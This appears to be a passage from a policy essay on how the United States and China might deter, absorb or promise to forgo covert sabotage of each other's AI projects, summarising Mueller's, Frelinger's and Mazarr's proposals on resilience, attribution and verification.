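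Protection may not discourage an attack that takes little effort, though. Mueller notes that if an attack takes almost no effort, even a tiny chance of success can make it worth trying. A state that already has an exploit and a foothold has done most of the work. If success would be worth 100 times the remaining effort, the state should attack whenever the chance of success is above 1 percent. A well-protected project might therefore suffer many secret attacks, most of them harmless.

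Threatening retaliation is also hard when the attacker expects to stay hidden, though Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may do little harm. He recommends getting better at identifying attackers, which would make secret sabotage riskier without threatening anyone who left the project alone. But a government that publicly proves who attacked it may have to reveal how it knows, as the Reagan administration did when it released the intercepts after the Soviets shot down Flight 007.

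A state can't protect its AI projects as fully as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. Mueller favours measures that avoid this conflict, such as extra backup capacity, which does little to threaten anyone. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power that AI would bring, because a rival that believed the claims would have more reason to attack.

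Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, would prepare the United States to withstand a rival's AI rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new military capabilities that a rival gained from AI. This could reduce its own temptation to use secret sabotage. If stopping a rival's project is worth 30 to a state and the rival's retaliation would do 10 in harm, sabotage looks worthwhile. If the state could withstand the rival's AI, so that stopping the project was worth only 8, it would do better not to use its footholds.

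Some of these countermeasures, such as a way to jam a rival's AI-controlled drones, might themselves depend on secrecy. They would protect the United States in a war, but as with other secret capabilities, the country would have trouble convincing anyone beforehand that they worked.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both become more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would give one side complete dominance. If he is right, each country would gain less by using up a rare exploit to delay one training run. But if progress is sudden, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, either country might break its promise as soon as it received a report that the other was about to succeed.

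Secret capabilities make the promise hard to verify. A state would lose a foothold by proving that it exists, and it can't prove that it has none because it could always be hiding another. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust between the United States and China for promises to be enough. He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI programmes, and some of that information would presumably come from the kind of access a saboteur needs. If Chinese engineers found American spyware in a training centre, the Americans could truthfully say they had only been watching, but the Chinese would have no way to be sure. If the Chinese had protected copies of the model and a second site ready to run it, they could at least risk waiting to find out.
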